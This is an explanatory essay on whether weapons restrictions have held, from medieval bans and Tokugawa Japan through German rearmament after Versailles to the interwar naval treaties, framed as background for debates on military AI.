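# Do restrictions on new weapons hold? The record from the interwar treaties to cyber weapons, and what it implies for military AI

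## What a weapons restriction is, and how to tell whether it has held

Arms control is any agreement or practice by which states limit the development, possession, number, spread or use of weapons. The idea is at least as old as the Laws of Manu, a Hindu legal text that forbade warriors to strike with barbed, poisoned or burning weapons. In 1675 France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed not to use poisoned bullets for the rest of their war, in the first known international agreement against poisoned weapons. Modern arms control treaties began in 1868, when Russia called the European powers together to outlaw exploding bullets. Between 1874 and 1938 the leading military powers met to discuss arms control in seventeen years, and many of those meetings produced no lasting result.

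Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the question of whether such limits work. Some campaigners want bans on particular AI-enabled weapons, while sceptics reply that a general-purpose technology developed largely by civilians will spread too widely for anyone to control. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues from history that a ban on all military AI is infeasible but that narrower limits may be possible. How far history supports this view depends on what counts as a restriction and what counts as success.

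### Kinds of restriction

Before an army can fire a weapon, someone has to acquire the underlying technology, build the weapon and store it. Restrictions apply at different stages of this process. Non-proliferation applies earliest and is meant to keep a weapon, or the technology behind it, from new holders, as with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A possession ban, such as the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions, forbids making, stockpiling or holding the weapon but does not restrict the underlying technology. A quantitative limit allows states to have the weapon but caps how many each may own or how large they may be, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did for battleships. A use restriction applies last, allowing states to keep the weapon but limiting when or against whom they may use it.

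States can apply several of these restrictions to the same weapon. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but left stockpiles legal. The Chemical Weapons Convention banned the stockpiles as well in 1993.

A restriction also does not have to be written down. Under tacit restraint, each side holds back because the other does. Scharre and Lamberth count this as arms control but think it is rare, because a formal agreement makes it much easier for both sides to know exactly what is prohibited.

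### How states check on each other

Verification is how one party checks whether another is keeping an agreement. Its most demanding form is inspection, in which outsiders enter the factories, bases or laboratories concerned. States often settle for unilateral monitoring, using their own spies and satellites as well as open sources. Whether monitoring is enough depends largely on how visible the weapon is. It is more likely to be enough for a battleship, which spends years in a dockyard, than for nerve gas, which a government can make indoors.

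Negotiators sometimes base a rule on what an observer can see. Several Cold War treaties limited or banned whole classes of missile, although the two sides were worried about the nuclear warheads. A rule against nuclear-armed missiles alone would have let each side keep conventional ones, and from outside the two are hard to tell apart.

Inspection access good enough to prove compliance may also reveal weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. This transparency–security trade-off makes governments reluctant to admit inspectors. When a technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, an inspector who finds it has not necessarily found a breach. Few governments will give up the civilian uses to eliminate the military ones. Police forces, for example, regularly use expanding bullets and riot-control gas, both of which many of their governments have renounced in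 war.

When checking turns up a violation, no court can compel a great power to comply, so much depends on reciprocity. Each side keeps the rule because it expects the other to answer a breach in kind. Scharre and Lamberth go further, saying that in the heat of war armies are restrained by fear of enemy reprisal, not by international disapproval. When they ratified the Geneva Protocol, many states declared that it would no longer bind them if an enemy used gas first.

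### What "held" can mean

People who say that a restriction held may mean any of four things: that the treaty stayed in force, that governments changed their behaviour in peacetime by building fewer weapons or none, that armies kept to the rule in war when breaking it might have given them an advantage, or that the world suffered less harm than it would have without the rule.

Scharre and Lamberth consider arms control successful when it restrains what states develop, produce, deploy or use. By that standard, an agreement that changes none of these has failed, however many governments signed it. They treat success as a matter of degree, because even the best-kept agreements have violators and some work only for a time.

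The four tests often give different answers for the same case. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, on the ground that they worsened the suffering of men already out of the fight. Armies today routinely break its literal terms by firing tracer rounds, small exploding rounds against equipment, and grenades under that weight. But they have not commonly used bullets meant to explode inside a human body, which cause the injury the signatories wanted to prevent.

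Biological weapons show the opposite pattern. The 1972 convention stayed in force while the Soviet Union, one of its leading parties, secretly built a new generation of the weapons it had just renounced. Anyone who checked only the treaty's legal status would have wrongly concluded that the restriction had held.

Gas is an even harder case to judge. A ban existed before each world war. Armies ignored it in the first and mostly kept to it in the second, although all the major powers had stocks of gas by then. The restraint in the second war was real, but it is much less clear that the treaty caused it. Scharre and Lamberth think the treaty helped as a common reference point but was not decisive; both sides knew by 1939 that using gas would bring retaliation without changing the result. The harm test is the most important of the tests, but it is hard to apply because it requires comparing a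 war with how it would have gone without the restriction.

How a government judges a weapons restriction also depends on what it wanted the restriction to achieve. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) separates three aims that negotiators tend to conflate. Some want disarmament, because they think that arms industries and military interests push countries into war. Others want stability, which means removing the weapons that reward whoever strikes first. A third group wants advantage, which means keeping dangerous states weaker than peaceful ones. The same agreement can satisfy one group and disappoint another. Advocates of disarmament praised the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles for eliminating a whole category of weapon and valued it as a first step, though it covered only two countries and only land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Someone who wanted a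 complete and permanent solution to a military problem would have judged the treaty less favourably because of what it left out.

### Two traps in reading the record

A simple count of bans kept and bans broken would mislead, because states choose what to ban and most readily give up the weapons they value least. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that many successful restrictions cover weapons that are not particularly effective. They compare chemical weapons with nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering but give their owners a decisive advantage. The states that have nuclear weapons have kept them. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has held well, but armies gave up little by accepting it, since they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. A high success rate among restrictions like that one is almost no evidence that a ban would hold for a weapon that militaries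 badly want.

The bias is not total, because most states have refrained from using gas even though it has some military value against troops who are ready for it. A soldier in a mask sees less, breathes with difficulty and shoots worse. It is therefore more useful to compare weapons of similar value, and to pay most attention to cases where a government gave up a weapon it thought would help it win.

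Memory biases the count in the opposite direction, toward failures. People remember the wrecks, casualties and speeches that follow a broken ban, but a successful ban leaves no such events to remember. Few people could name the Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor. The treaty may have prevented an undersea arms race, or perhaps no navy wanted one, in which case the promise was easy to keep.

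For early periods, the evidence may not even show whether people obeyed a restriction. Scharre and Lamberth consulted Torkel Brekke, a scholar of the ethics of war in Asia, about the ancient Hindu prohibitions. He told them that a clearly stated norm most probably indicates that the practice was contested. Someone may have written the rule down because warriors kept breaking it.

### The crossbow ban of 1139

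The standard example of a futile weapons ban is the medieval Church's ban on the crossbow. Pope Urban II condemned the weapon in 1097, and in 1139 the Second Lateran Council, under Innocent II, forbade crossbowmen and archers to practise their art against Christians, on pain of anathema, a solemn expulsion from the Church. The council's ban was a use restriction with a religious penalty and no means of verification. It protected only Christians, so every ruler could still own crossbows and train men to shoot them.

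By the end of the century, European armies widely used crossbows, and in France they remained the standard archery weapon until firearms gradually displaced them. Scharre and Lamberth call the ban a total failure and attribute the hostility behind it to politics. A crossbow let a commoner with little training kill an armoured knight, which threatened the people at the top of the social order. Those same people then hired crossbowmen because their enemies did.

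The canon's text supports this story less well than the retellings suggest. In H. J. Schroeder's translation, in Medieval Sourcebook's *The Canons of the Second Lateran Council*, the ban covers "slingers and archers" and does not mention crossbows. A Polish study, *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, reads it as covering both bows and crossbows. If the council meant ordinary archers too, a special fear of the crossbow cannot have been its only motive. Schroeder doubted that the canon concerned war and took it to refer to a kind of tournament in which men shot arrows and other projectiles for a wager.

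If Schroeder was right, the canon, which is the most famous failure in arms control, was a rule about a dangerous sport. The Polish study takes the more usual view that it applied to combat between Christians, and finds that it seems to have had no major impact. On that reading, the ban fails every test based on how people behaved. Either way, it is weak evidence about agreements between states, because no ruler had negotiated it and none could check whether a neighbour was complying.

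### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Writers often contrast the crossbow with the case of Japan, which is supposed to have given up guns for some 250 years. *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, introduced the story to English readers. Scharre and Lamberth base their account largely on that book.

Japanese warlords took up matchlock guns in the mid-1500s, and tens of thousands of their soldiers carried them into Korea in 1592. In 1603 Tokugawa Ieyasu ended a long period of civil war and founded the shogunate, the military government that ruled until 1867. The shogunate restricted guns by controlling their production. In 1607 it ordered all gunsmiths to move to the city of Nagahama, where every gun order needed the government's approval, and from 1609 it paid the smiths a salary whether they made guns or not. Official output fell to a few dozen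 large guns in even years and 250 to 300 small ones in odd years. At that rate, a century of production would have supplied at most 15,000 small guns to a warrior class of half a million. The shogunate never officially banned the gun, according to Kirkus Reviews' (1979) summary of Perrin.

Perrin concluded that people can control technology if they choose to. In *a giant step back* (1979), the reviewer for Dartmouth Alumni Magazine was not persuaded that an unusual case from Japan, then a closed, feudal country in a long peace, could support so general a claim. The record of Tudor England, which had a foreign rival to worry about as Japan did not, supports the reviewer's doubt. Henry VIII restricted guns to the wealthy in 1523, but in 1543, the year he went to war with France, he opened gun ownership to every male aged sixteen or over.

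Historians of Japan have a more basic objection, that the country never gave up its guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) brings together their findings from local archives. The "sword hunt" of 1588, often cited as the start of disarmament, required villagers to surrender firearms too, but officials cared mainly about who could carry swords in public, since swords marked the warrior class. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops. In major parts of the Kumamoto domain, they had 1,630 in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors owned 200. After a large uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels, and his successor promptly gave them back.

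These counts seriously weaken the claim that the society was nearly gun-free. In 1641, the Kumamoto villagers alone held as many guns as Nagahama's official small-gun output would have supplied in about fourteen years, so that output is a poor guide to how many guns the country contained. The counts do not show that production stayed high or that guns remained important in war, and much of Perrin's account may still be correct on those points.

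Enomoto describes a restriction that is in some ways more interesting than the one Perrin thought he had found. People kept their guns but stopped shooting each other with them. This was partly due to coercion, since an ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village whose people used bows, spears or firearms in a quarrel over land or water. It was also partly due to administration, with domains keeping registers and villages deciding who could be trusted with a gun. But historians also see an informal agreement between lords and villagers that neither would fire on the other. Villagers who brought guns to protests used them to signal. By the mid-eighteenth century the central government generally forbade lords to shoot at protesters unless the protesters had used firearms themselves, an almost purely reciprocal rule. The restriction failed as a ban on possession, which it never quite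 was, but held up well as a restriction on use backed by tacit restraint.

Whether gunmaking declined because of the shogunate's controls or because peace left guns without a purpose remains in dispute. Scharre and Lamberth lean towards peace, since for 250 years there were hardly any battles in which firearms would have been useful. Alexander Astroth, quoted in lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (2021), argues that gunmaking and innovation stopped because the shogunate deliberately ended them. According to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a page from Japan's tourism ministry (MLIT), some domains quietly built up arsenals despite the limits, and the lord of Sendai sent craftsmen to learn the trade in secret and then set up a hidden gun works. That lords took such risks suggests they still considered guns useful, which favours Astroth's view. It seems likely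 that peace made the controls easier to accept and that the controls, although some domains evaded them, helped to keep the peace.

The shogun's restrictions could not bind a power outside his authority. When Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy sailed into Tokyo Bay in 1853, the cannon guarding the coast were more than two hundred years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds, while his ships carried 64-pounders. The shogunate fell fourteen years later, and by the end of the century its successors had built armed forces on a par with those of the European great powers.

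## Germany disarmed and rearmed, 1919–1935

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in June 1919, was the attempt by the victors of the First World War to restrict German arms. It combined possession bans with quantitative limits and let foreign inspectors go anywhere in the country. Less than sixteen years later, Germany openly repudiated the arms clauses. But it had destroyed most of its weapons, and the Allies knew about much of the cheating, so the record is more mixed than people suggest when they cite the case, as they often do, as proof that a determined government will get round any restriction.

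### The terms

*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) lists the main limits that the Treaty of Versailles placed on Germany. By 31 March 1920 Germany had to cut its army to 100,000 men, of whom no more than 4,000 could be officers. It could have no military aircraft, tanks, heavy artillery, chemical weapons or submarines, and its navy could keep six battleships and thirty smaller warships. The treaty abolished the General Staff, which had planned Germany's wars, and banned conscription. Officers had to serve for 25 years and other soldiers for 12, so that the army could not build up a large reserve by training many young men for short periods. Only factories approved by the Allies could make arms.

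Germany had no part in drafting these terms. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) traces them to bargaining among the victors, who had not made disarmament a war aim. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, was campaigning to end conscription, and a weaker Germany would let him bring British troops home. Britain wanted a volunteer German army and France wanted a conscript one, since each feared that the choice would set a precedent for its own forces. France accepted volunteers in return for a lower limit on the army's size, which fell in stages from 400,000 men to 100,000. The preamble presented German disarmament as a step towards limits on the arms of all nations, and German governments later demanded that the Allies keep that promise.

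### The inspectors

Three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control monitored compliance with the army, naval and air clauses. The largest, the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, had 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men, according to its president, the French general Charles Nollet. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, consider that too few for the job, but the commission still carried out 33,381 inspections by Tanner's count. It cost 21.8 million gold marks, all charged to Germany, according to the notes in the U.S. State Department's annotated text of the treaty, *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*.

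The Germans had to destroy the weapons themselves while the inspectors supervised. By the spring of 1922, according to New York Times figures that Tanner quotes, they had destroyed almost 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns, 35.7 million loaded shells and mines, and more than 13,000 aircraft.

Nobody knew exactly what weapons Germany had left, because nobody had counted its arsenal at the start. The treaty came into force only in January 1920, after a long wait for the United States, whose Senate rejected it. In the meantime, hundreds of thousands of weapons had passed to civilians, paramilitary groups had armed themselves, and the German army said it had already destroyed some of its stocks. The inspectors also had to decide what counted as war material. J. H. Morgan, a British general on the commission, asked whether a field kitchen counted, or an unbored ingot of gun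 steel. A colleague pointed out that practically the same machinery made sporting and military rifles.

German liaison officers were supposed to help the inspectors but often delayed them, and sites usually had warning of "surprise" visits. The commission turned to informers, offering up to 2.5 per cent of the value of any hidden arms they helped it find. At one plant in Saxony, the inspectors found 600 concealed gun barrels.

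Threats did more than rewards to make Germany disarm. At a conference at Spa in July 1920, and in an ultimatum from London in 1921, the Allies threatened to occupy German territory unless Germany disarmed faster. By the autumn of 1921 Germany had met most of the terms. But when French and Belgian troops did occupy the Ruhr in January 1923, over unpaid reparations rather than arms, Germany responded with passive resistance, and inspections largely stopped for almost two years.

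The Allies then ordered a general inspection, which took five months and more than 2,000 site visits. It found that Germany had complied in 95 per cent of cases. The rest included some serious violations: the army still had a general staff in all but name, it was training irregular troops, and some arms factories had not converted to civilian work. The Allies at first kept their troops in the Rhineland because of these violations. In October 1925 Germany signed the Locarno Pact, which guaranteed its western borders and the demilitarised Rhineland, and the Allies lost interest in the remaining violations. They left the northern Rhineland in January 1926 and withdrew the Military Control Commission on 31 January 1927.

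Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the French head of the Allied military committee, announced that Germany had fully complied. Time wrote in *Momentous Transition* that "Marshal Foch of all men best knows it is not true," though the magazine thought Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe. The League of Nations inherited the right to investigate but never carried out an inspection.

### Secret evasion in the 1920s

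The German army had been evading the treaty since 1920. It kept the General Staff under a new name, the Truppenamt, or Troops Office. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army until 1926, used the long terms of service to train his 100,000 men as the professional core of a much larger force. The additional men could come from the police, which never shrank to the size the treaty required, and from large paramilitary groups, which recruited heavily among demobilised soldiers. Together these bodies had hundreds of thousands of men.

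Much of the weapons work moved abroad, where the inspectors could not go. Krupp, the best-known German arms firm, developed guns and tanks at its plants in Sweden and the Netherlands. Koch and colleagues note that this may not have broken the treaty, which did not explicitly forbid German-owned firms to make arms in other countries. From 1925 a team of Krupp designers working under a false name drew up a family of tanks, called light, medium and heavy tractors. Secret production of prototypes began the next year.

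German shipyards kept designing submarines through IvS, an engineering office they set up in the Netherlands in 1922. German-designed boats went to Japan, Spain, Finland and Turkey. The last three let Germans run the sea trials, so sailors as well as shipbuilders kept in practice.

Germany's most secret partner was the Soviet Union, with which it signed the Treaty of Rapallo in 1922. Seeckt hoped Soviet factories would produce aircraft, ships, munitions and poison gas for Germany on a large scale. Most of these plans failed because the Soviet economy was so weak, although the German firm Junkers built aircraft there and Krupp shipped home many shells. Training and testing were more successful. Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at Lipetsk, an airfield south-east of Moscow that the German military used from 1925 to 1933, and every German aircraft maker tested its prototypes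 there. Kama, a tank school near Kazan, took its first German students in 1929 and closed in 1933.

At home, civil aviation provided cover for military flying because aircraft are dual-use. The War Ministry secretly paid for private flying, and Lufthansa, the state airline founded in 1926, gave the military a respectable way to test aircraft and train crews. The Allies' air inspectors were leaving as Lufthansa started. Their commission had closed in 1922, and according to the U.S. State Department, the small committee that replaced it lasted only until August 1926.

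This activity produced few weapons. Tanner calculates that if Germany had mobilised every man it had trained illegally, its army would still have been smaller than France's standing forces and would have had no heavy weapons. He takes the research and testing more seriously, because they kept German industry from falling behind. Seeckt even saw an advantage in having to scrap his old equipment, because a rebuilt German army would start with new designs while the French and British armies had huge stocks of ageing material. For about a decade, the treaty severely limited how many weapons Germany had but did much less to limit what its officers and engineers knew.

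### Rearmament under Hitler, 1933–1935

Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. He continued to rearm in secret for two years, but on a much larger scale. According to Koch and colleagues, Krupp's orders were for 100 tanks by March 1934 and another 650 over the following year. By 1934 the navy had smuggled in the parts for twelve submarines and was storing them at Kiel for assembly.

On 9 March 1935 the government announced that the ban on an air force no longer bound it. On 16 March it brought back conscription and said the new army would have 36 divisions, which meant about 500,000 men, five times the treaty limit.

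No power tried to reverse the decision. In April 1935 the British, French and Italian prime ministers met at Stresa and agreed to oppose any further German attempt to change the treaty. The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 18 June then allowed Germany a fleet of up to 35 per cent of British tonnage and made its submarines legal. British ministers hoped to keep some limit on the German navy, but they gave up the naval clauses of Versailles and broke the common front formed at Stresa.

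In March 1936 German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland. France would act only if Britain joined it, and Britain referred the matter to the League. Koch and colleagues report that historians agree a French or British attack would have succeeded quickly, since the German force was undermanned and short of equipment. The Allies, especially the French, thought the force was far stronger. Germany had earlier used deception to hide banned weapons, but by then it was using deception to hide how few weapons it had.

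### Verification or enforcement

One explanation for the collapse is that inspectors cannot disarm a government that does not want to disarm. A 1944 study, cited in the TribLive newspaper article *What arms inspections wrought*, reached that conclusion. German officials withheld reliable figures, and the study held that the Allies could have overcome this only through "a complete and prolonged military occupation". The best evidence for this view is Germany's work in the Soviet Union. The commission could go anywhere in Germany but had no right to visit the Soviet sites at Lipetsk and Kama.

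Burns and Urquidi report that, judging by captured German documents, the inspectors inside Germany uncovered all the significant infractions of 1920–22, though they caution that treaty violators may not leave written records. The Allies still knew enough to act. In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, described the army's evasions in a long speech to the German parliament. Apart from the Soviet connection, the Allies had known most of what he said for years, and the speech did not delay the commission's departure the following month. By March 1935 Hitler had announced the violations himself, so detection was no longer at issue.

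The failure is therefore better described as one of enforcement. Koch and colleagues attribute it to a difference in stakes. German governments badly wanted to restore the country's power, while Britain cared more about stability than about particular clauses, and after the Ruhr crisis France did not feel able to act without Britain. The British feared, probably rightly, that enforcing the terms through a long occupation would destabilise the Weimar Republic, Germany's new democracy. Koch and colleagues doubt that anything short of armed conflict could have stopped Hitler's programme after 1933.

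Tanner argues that the post-war order broke down more because the victors never disarmed themselves than because they had imposed disarmament on Germany.

### The World Disarmament Conference, 1932–1934

The victors' main attempt to keep that promise was the World Disarmament Conference, which the League opened in Geneva in February 1932. It produced no limits on armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use British Cabinet and Admiralty papers to argue that the conference failed because of the transparency–security trade-off, which they see as the main obstacle to arms control in general.

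Governments had recognised the difficulty a decade earlier. In 1921 the British Foreign Office was worried about "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation". A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and in a war an air force might convert the airliners themselves. Armies were almost as hard to limit. Any country's men of military age were potential soldiers, and conscription let it call them up quickly. British officials noted in 1921 that conscription would also supply the French air force with skilled mechanics from every trade. In theory, states could have made cheating on land easier to see by banning civilian motor vehicles along with military ones, but few economies could have borne the cost.

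France therefore insisted on inspections. Inspections under the Versailles treaty had shown that land and air forces could be checked, and British and French officials both accepted that the system had worked in Germany. But the victors had imposed it on a defeated enemy, and Britain did not want it at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some British stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. When ministers discussed inspections in June 1933, the First Lord of the Admiralty also referred to the low stocks, which he called the "bareness of the cupboard".

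British ministers worried most about what inspections would reveal to France. Britain had promised at Locarno to defend France against a German attack, and the ministers feared inspections would show the French that this promise "was, in fact, of no use at all". American officials worried that inspectors would let Japan learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

These papers explain well why Britain refused inspections. They are weaker evidence about why the conference failed, since France wanted inspections to keep Germany militarily inferior and Germany was demanding equality. It is hard to see what terms both would have signed, even if Britain had opened all its depots to inspectors. Hitler made the question moot in October 1933 by withdrawing Germany from the conference. The conference's failure also helped him later. Burns and Urquidi think the broken promise of general disarmament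 did much to prepare British and American opinion for Germany's repudiation of the treaty.

In the same 1932 memorandum, however, the Admiralty called inspectors "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of warships or the size of their guns, which no navy could hide. The naval powers had been limiting both by treaty since 1922.

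## Limits on warships, 1922–1936

The victors of the First World War dictated Germany's limits, but they had to negotiate the limits on their own navies. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy met in Washington in November 1921 and signed a treaty on 6 February 1922. It capped their capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers by which governments then measured sea power. The treaty took effect in August 1923 and lasted until the end of 1936. Two conferences in London produced a treaty in 1930 that extended the limits and a much weaker one in 1936 that was meant to replace them. None of the three treaties provided for inspectors. The first two capped the total tonnage of fleets as well as the size of ships, while the third limited only the size and guns of individual ships.

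### The Washington terms

The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), capped the total weight of each navy's capital ships: 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan (three-fifths of the American total), and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a bore of more than 16 inches. Aircraft carriers, then a new kind of ship, had separate caps: 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. A single carrier could normally weigh no more than 27,000 tons.

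These figures meant little unless every navy weighed its ships the same way, so the negotiators settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers.

The treaty also barred the powers, with a few listed exceptions, from laying the keel of any new capital ship for ten years from 12 November 1921. After that, they could only replace existing ships once those ships were twenty years old.

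Other clauses closed loopholes in the caps. German firms had evaded the Versailles treaty by working abroad, but the Washington powers could not build an oversized warship even for a foreign customer, and could not give or sell their surplus ships to another navy. The only way they could prepare merchant ships for war in peacetime was to stiffen the decks for guns of up to six inches.

The treaty listed by name the capital ships that each power could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of their other capital ships, including those still under construction. They had six months to remove or destroy each ship's guns, ammunition, range-finders and radio, along with either its side armour or its engines. They had eighteen months to sink the ship or break it up, though each power could keep one as a target.

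Under the treaty, Britain had to give up working battleships to get new ones. It could keep 22 capital ships, totalling 580,450 tons, and build two more of up to 35,000 tons each. When it finished the new ships, it had to scrap the *Thunderer*, *King George V*, *Ajax* and *Centurion*, losing 91,500 tons to gain 70,000. That would leave it with 20 ships totalling 558,950 tons, still above the 525,000-ton cap. The cap applied to replacements, so Britain would come down to it only as it renewed the rest of the fleet.

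Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025) estimates that the five navies together scrapped more than 1.6 million tons of capital ships, old and new. That is roughly the weight of 45 battleships of the maximum size the treaty allowed.

### Why Japan accepted 60 per cent

Japanese naval officers believed they needed at least 70 per cent of the American tonnage in capital ships to win a war against the United States, according to the Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy*. The treaty gave them 60 per cent. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the delegation, accepted this because the treaty would also shrink the US Navy, making it less of a threat to Japan's interests in the Pacific, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

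The economic figures supported him. When the talks began, Japan had 55 per cent as many capital ships as the United States but only 18 per cent of its economic output, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. In an unrestricted race, Japan would probably have fallen far below 60 per cent. Katō's chief naval aide drew the opposite conclusion from America's industrial strength. He thought war was inevitable and that Japan had to prepare for it as thoroughly as possible.

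Two concessions made the ratio easier to accept. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a powerful new battleship, and in exchange the Americans completed two of their own (Naval Gazing, 2018). The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed to build no new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. This ban covered Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii.

The clause on bases may have mattered more to Japan than the ten per cent it was denied in the ratio. The US Navy had planned to make Guam its forward base, because the western Pacific was 5,000 miles or more from the American west coast and 3,000 from Pearl Harbor. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Japan accepted the ratio in return for the promise to leave Guam undeveloped. Without that base, any American fleet sent against Japan would have to fight far from a dockyard.

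### The race moves to cruisers

The Washington treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many a navy could have. Navies that could no longer compete in battleships began to build cruisers up to these limits. This was a problem for Britain, which needed many cruisers to protect its trade and found the 10,000-ton type too expensive. Britain, the United States and Japan tried to agree on further cruiser limits at Geneva in 1927 and failed.

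Carriers also benefited from the treaty. It let each power build two of up to 33,000 tons, using capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap, and the United States and Japan each converted two. The treaty did not count ships of 10,000 tons or less as carriers, so a navy could build as many small ones as it liked.

The London treaty of April 1930 closed most of these gaps. Its text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, counted carriers of every size and limited most submarines to 2,000 tons. It extended the ban on new battleships to the end of 1936, except for some replacements France and Italy were already entitled to build. The three largest navies together had to give up nine more capital ships, totaling 225,650 tons by the 1922 figures, though each navy could keep one, partly disarmed, for training. That left the United States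 and Britain with fifteen capital ships each and Japan with nine.

The main change was a set of tonnage caps for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, shown here with the 1922 caps. Heavy cruisers were those with guns larger than 6.1 inches.

| Class | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
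| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Japan did better in heavy cruisers than the treaty limits alone suggest. The United States agreed to build the last three of its eighteen heavy cruisers slowly, and it planned to have only fifteen, totalling 150,000 tons, by 1935. Japan's allowance was 72 per cent of that tonnage. In every class that the 1930 treaty newly capped, Japan had therefore secured about 70 per cent or more of the American tonnage, at least for the first few years.

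France and Italy did not accept the new caps, so the other three powers added an escalator clause. It let any of the three exceed its caps if warship building by an outside power threatened its security, and the other two could then expand in proportion.

### Checking without inspectors

Each power had to tell the others when it laid a keel and when it finished a ship, and to report the ship's displacement, length, beam and draught. The treaties gave nobody the right to verify these reports by on-site inspection, but Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections were unnecessary. Battleships were enormous and usually built in the open, where spies could watch them and newspapers could report on them. They also took years to complete, so rivals would have plenty of time to respond to cheating.

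The governments concerned also thought warships were hard to build in secret. In its 1932 memorandum, the Admiralty saw "no real doubt as to the facts" about ship numbers or gun sizes. In 1921 British officials had expected to hear "from one source or another" if a rival began a battleship or even a submarine. France argued at the Washington conference that a country could hardly prepare a dockyard and lay a keel "without the world knowing it".

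In the 1920s the Japanese navy made it easy for the United States to gather information about its forces. According to Pyke's *Blinded by the Rising Sun* (2016), a study based on American intelligence files, the US naval attaché in Tokyo wrote to the Navy Ministry with questions about its air service and received full answers. At a meeting in 1925, a Japanese officer expressed interest in exchanging photographs of every ship and aircraft in service.

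Ships' weight was harder to check than their number, because an observer on the shore cannot see how thick a ship's armour is. The Admiralty accepted that spies would miss small excesses but thought they would readily detect a large one. Navies took advantage of this margin. Italy's Zara-class cruisers, nominally 10,000 tons, displaced more than 11,000. Baird Maritime's *Book Review* of Robert Stern's history *The Battleship Holiday* concludes that all the main naval powers bent the rules to some degree. Cheating on this scale made individual ships somewhat better protected or armed, but it did not change which navy was stronger.

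### Japan gives notice

The ratio split the Japanese navy. The Treaty Faction thought that 60 per cent was the best Japan could get and that Japan would lose a building race, while the Fleet Faction wanted to renounce the treaties and build. By 1934 the Fleet Faction's view had become government policy. In a speech in Philadelphia in November 1934, Ambassador Hirosi Saito called the ratio system inappropriate and proposed one upper limit for all navies (reproduced in *No Ratios*, Papers Past).

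Talks in London that autumn suggest that Japan objected more to the ratio itself than to having fewer battleships. The negotiators discussed a building programme under which Britain would add six capital ships and 17,500 tons of submarines, and Japan would add two capital ships and 60,000 tons of submarines. The World War II Multimedia Database gives these figures but notes that the Japanese delegates refused to take responsibility for the Japanese ones.

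Under the Washington treaty, any of the five powers could end the treaty for all of them in 1936 if it gave notice by 31 December 1934. Japan asked the others to join it in giving notice, but none would, and it gave notice alone on 29 December. In the accompanying note (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*), Saito denied that Japan had any intention of "naval aggrandisement". The Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) reports that when the government took its decision earlier that month, senior naval officers joyfully sent the news by wireless to squadrons and bases.

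Japan left under the treaty's own exit clause and remained bound for two more years. The American *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (Hull, 1934) expressed "genuine regret" but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. Germany, by contrast, openly broke its treaty less than three months after Japan gave notice.

### The 1936 treaty and the *Yamato*

Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, and in March the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without it. NavWeaps' text of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* contains no caps on total tonnage. The treaty kept the 35,000-ton limit for a battleship and lowered the gun limit from 16 inches to 14, but the 16-inch limit would return if any of the Washington powers had not accepted 14 inches by April 1937. The signatories relied mainly on openness. Each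 had to announce its building programme every year and give the details of each ship at least four months before laying the keel.

The treaty also had an escalator clause. If a country outside the treaty built a ship beyond the limits, any party could notify the others, consult them for three months and then exceed the limits itself.

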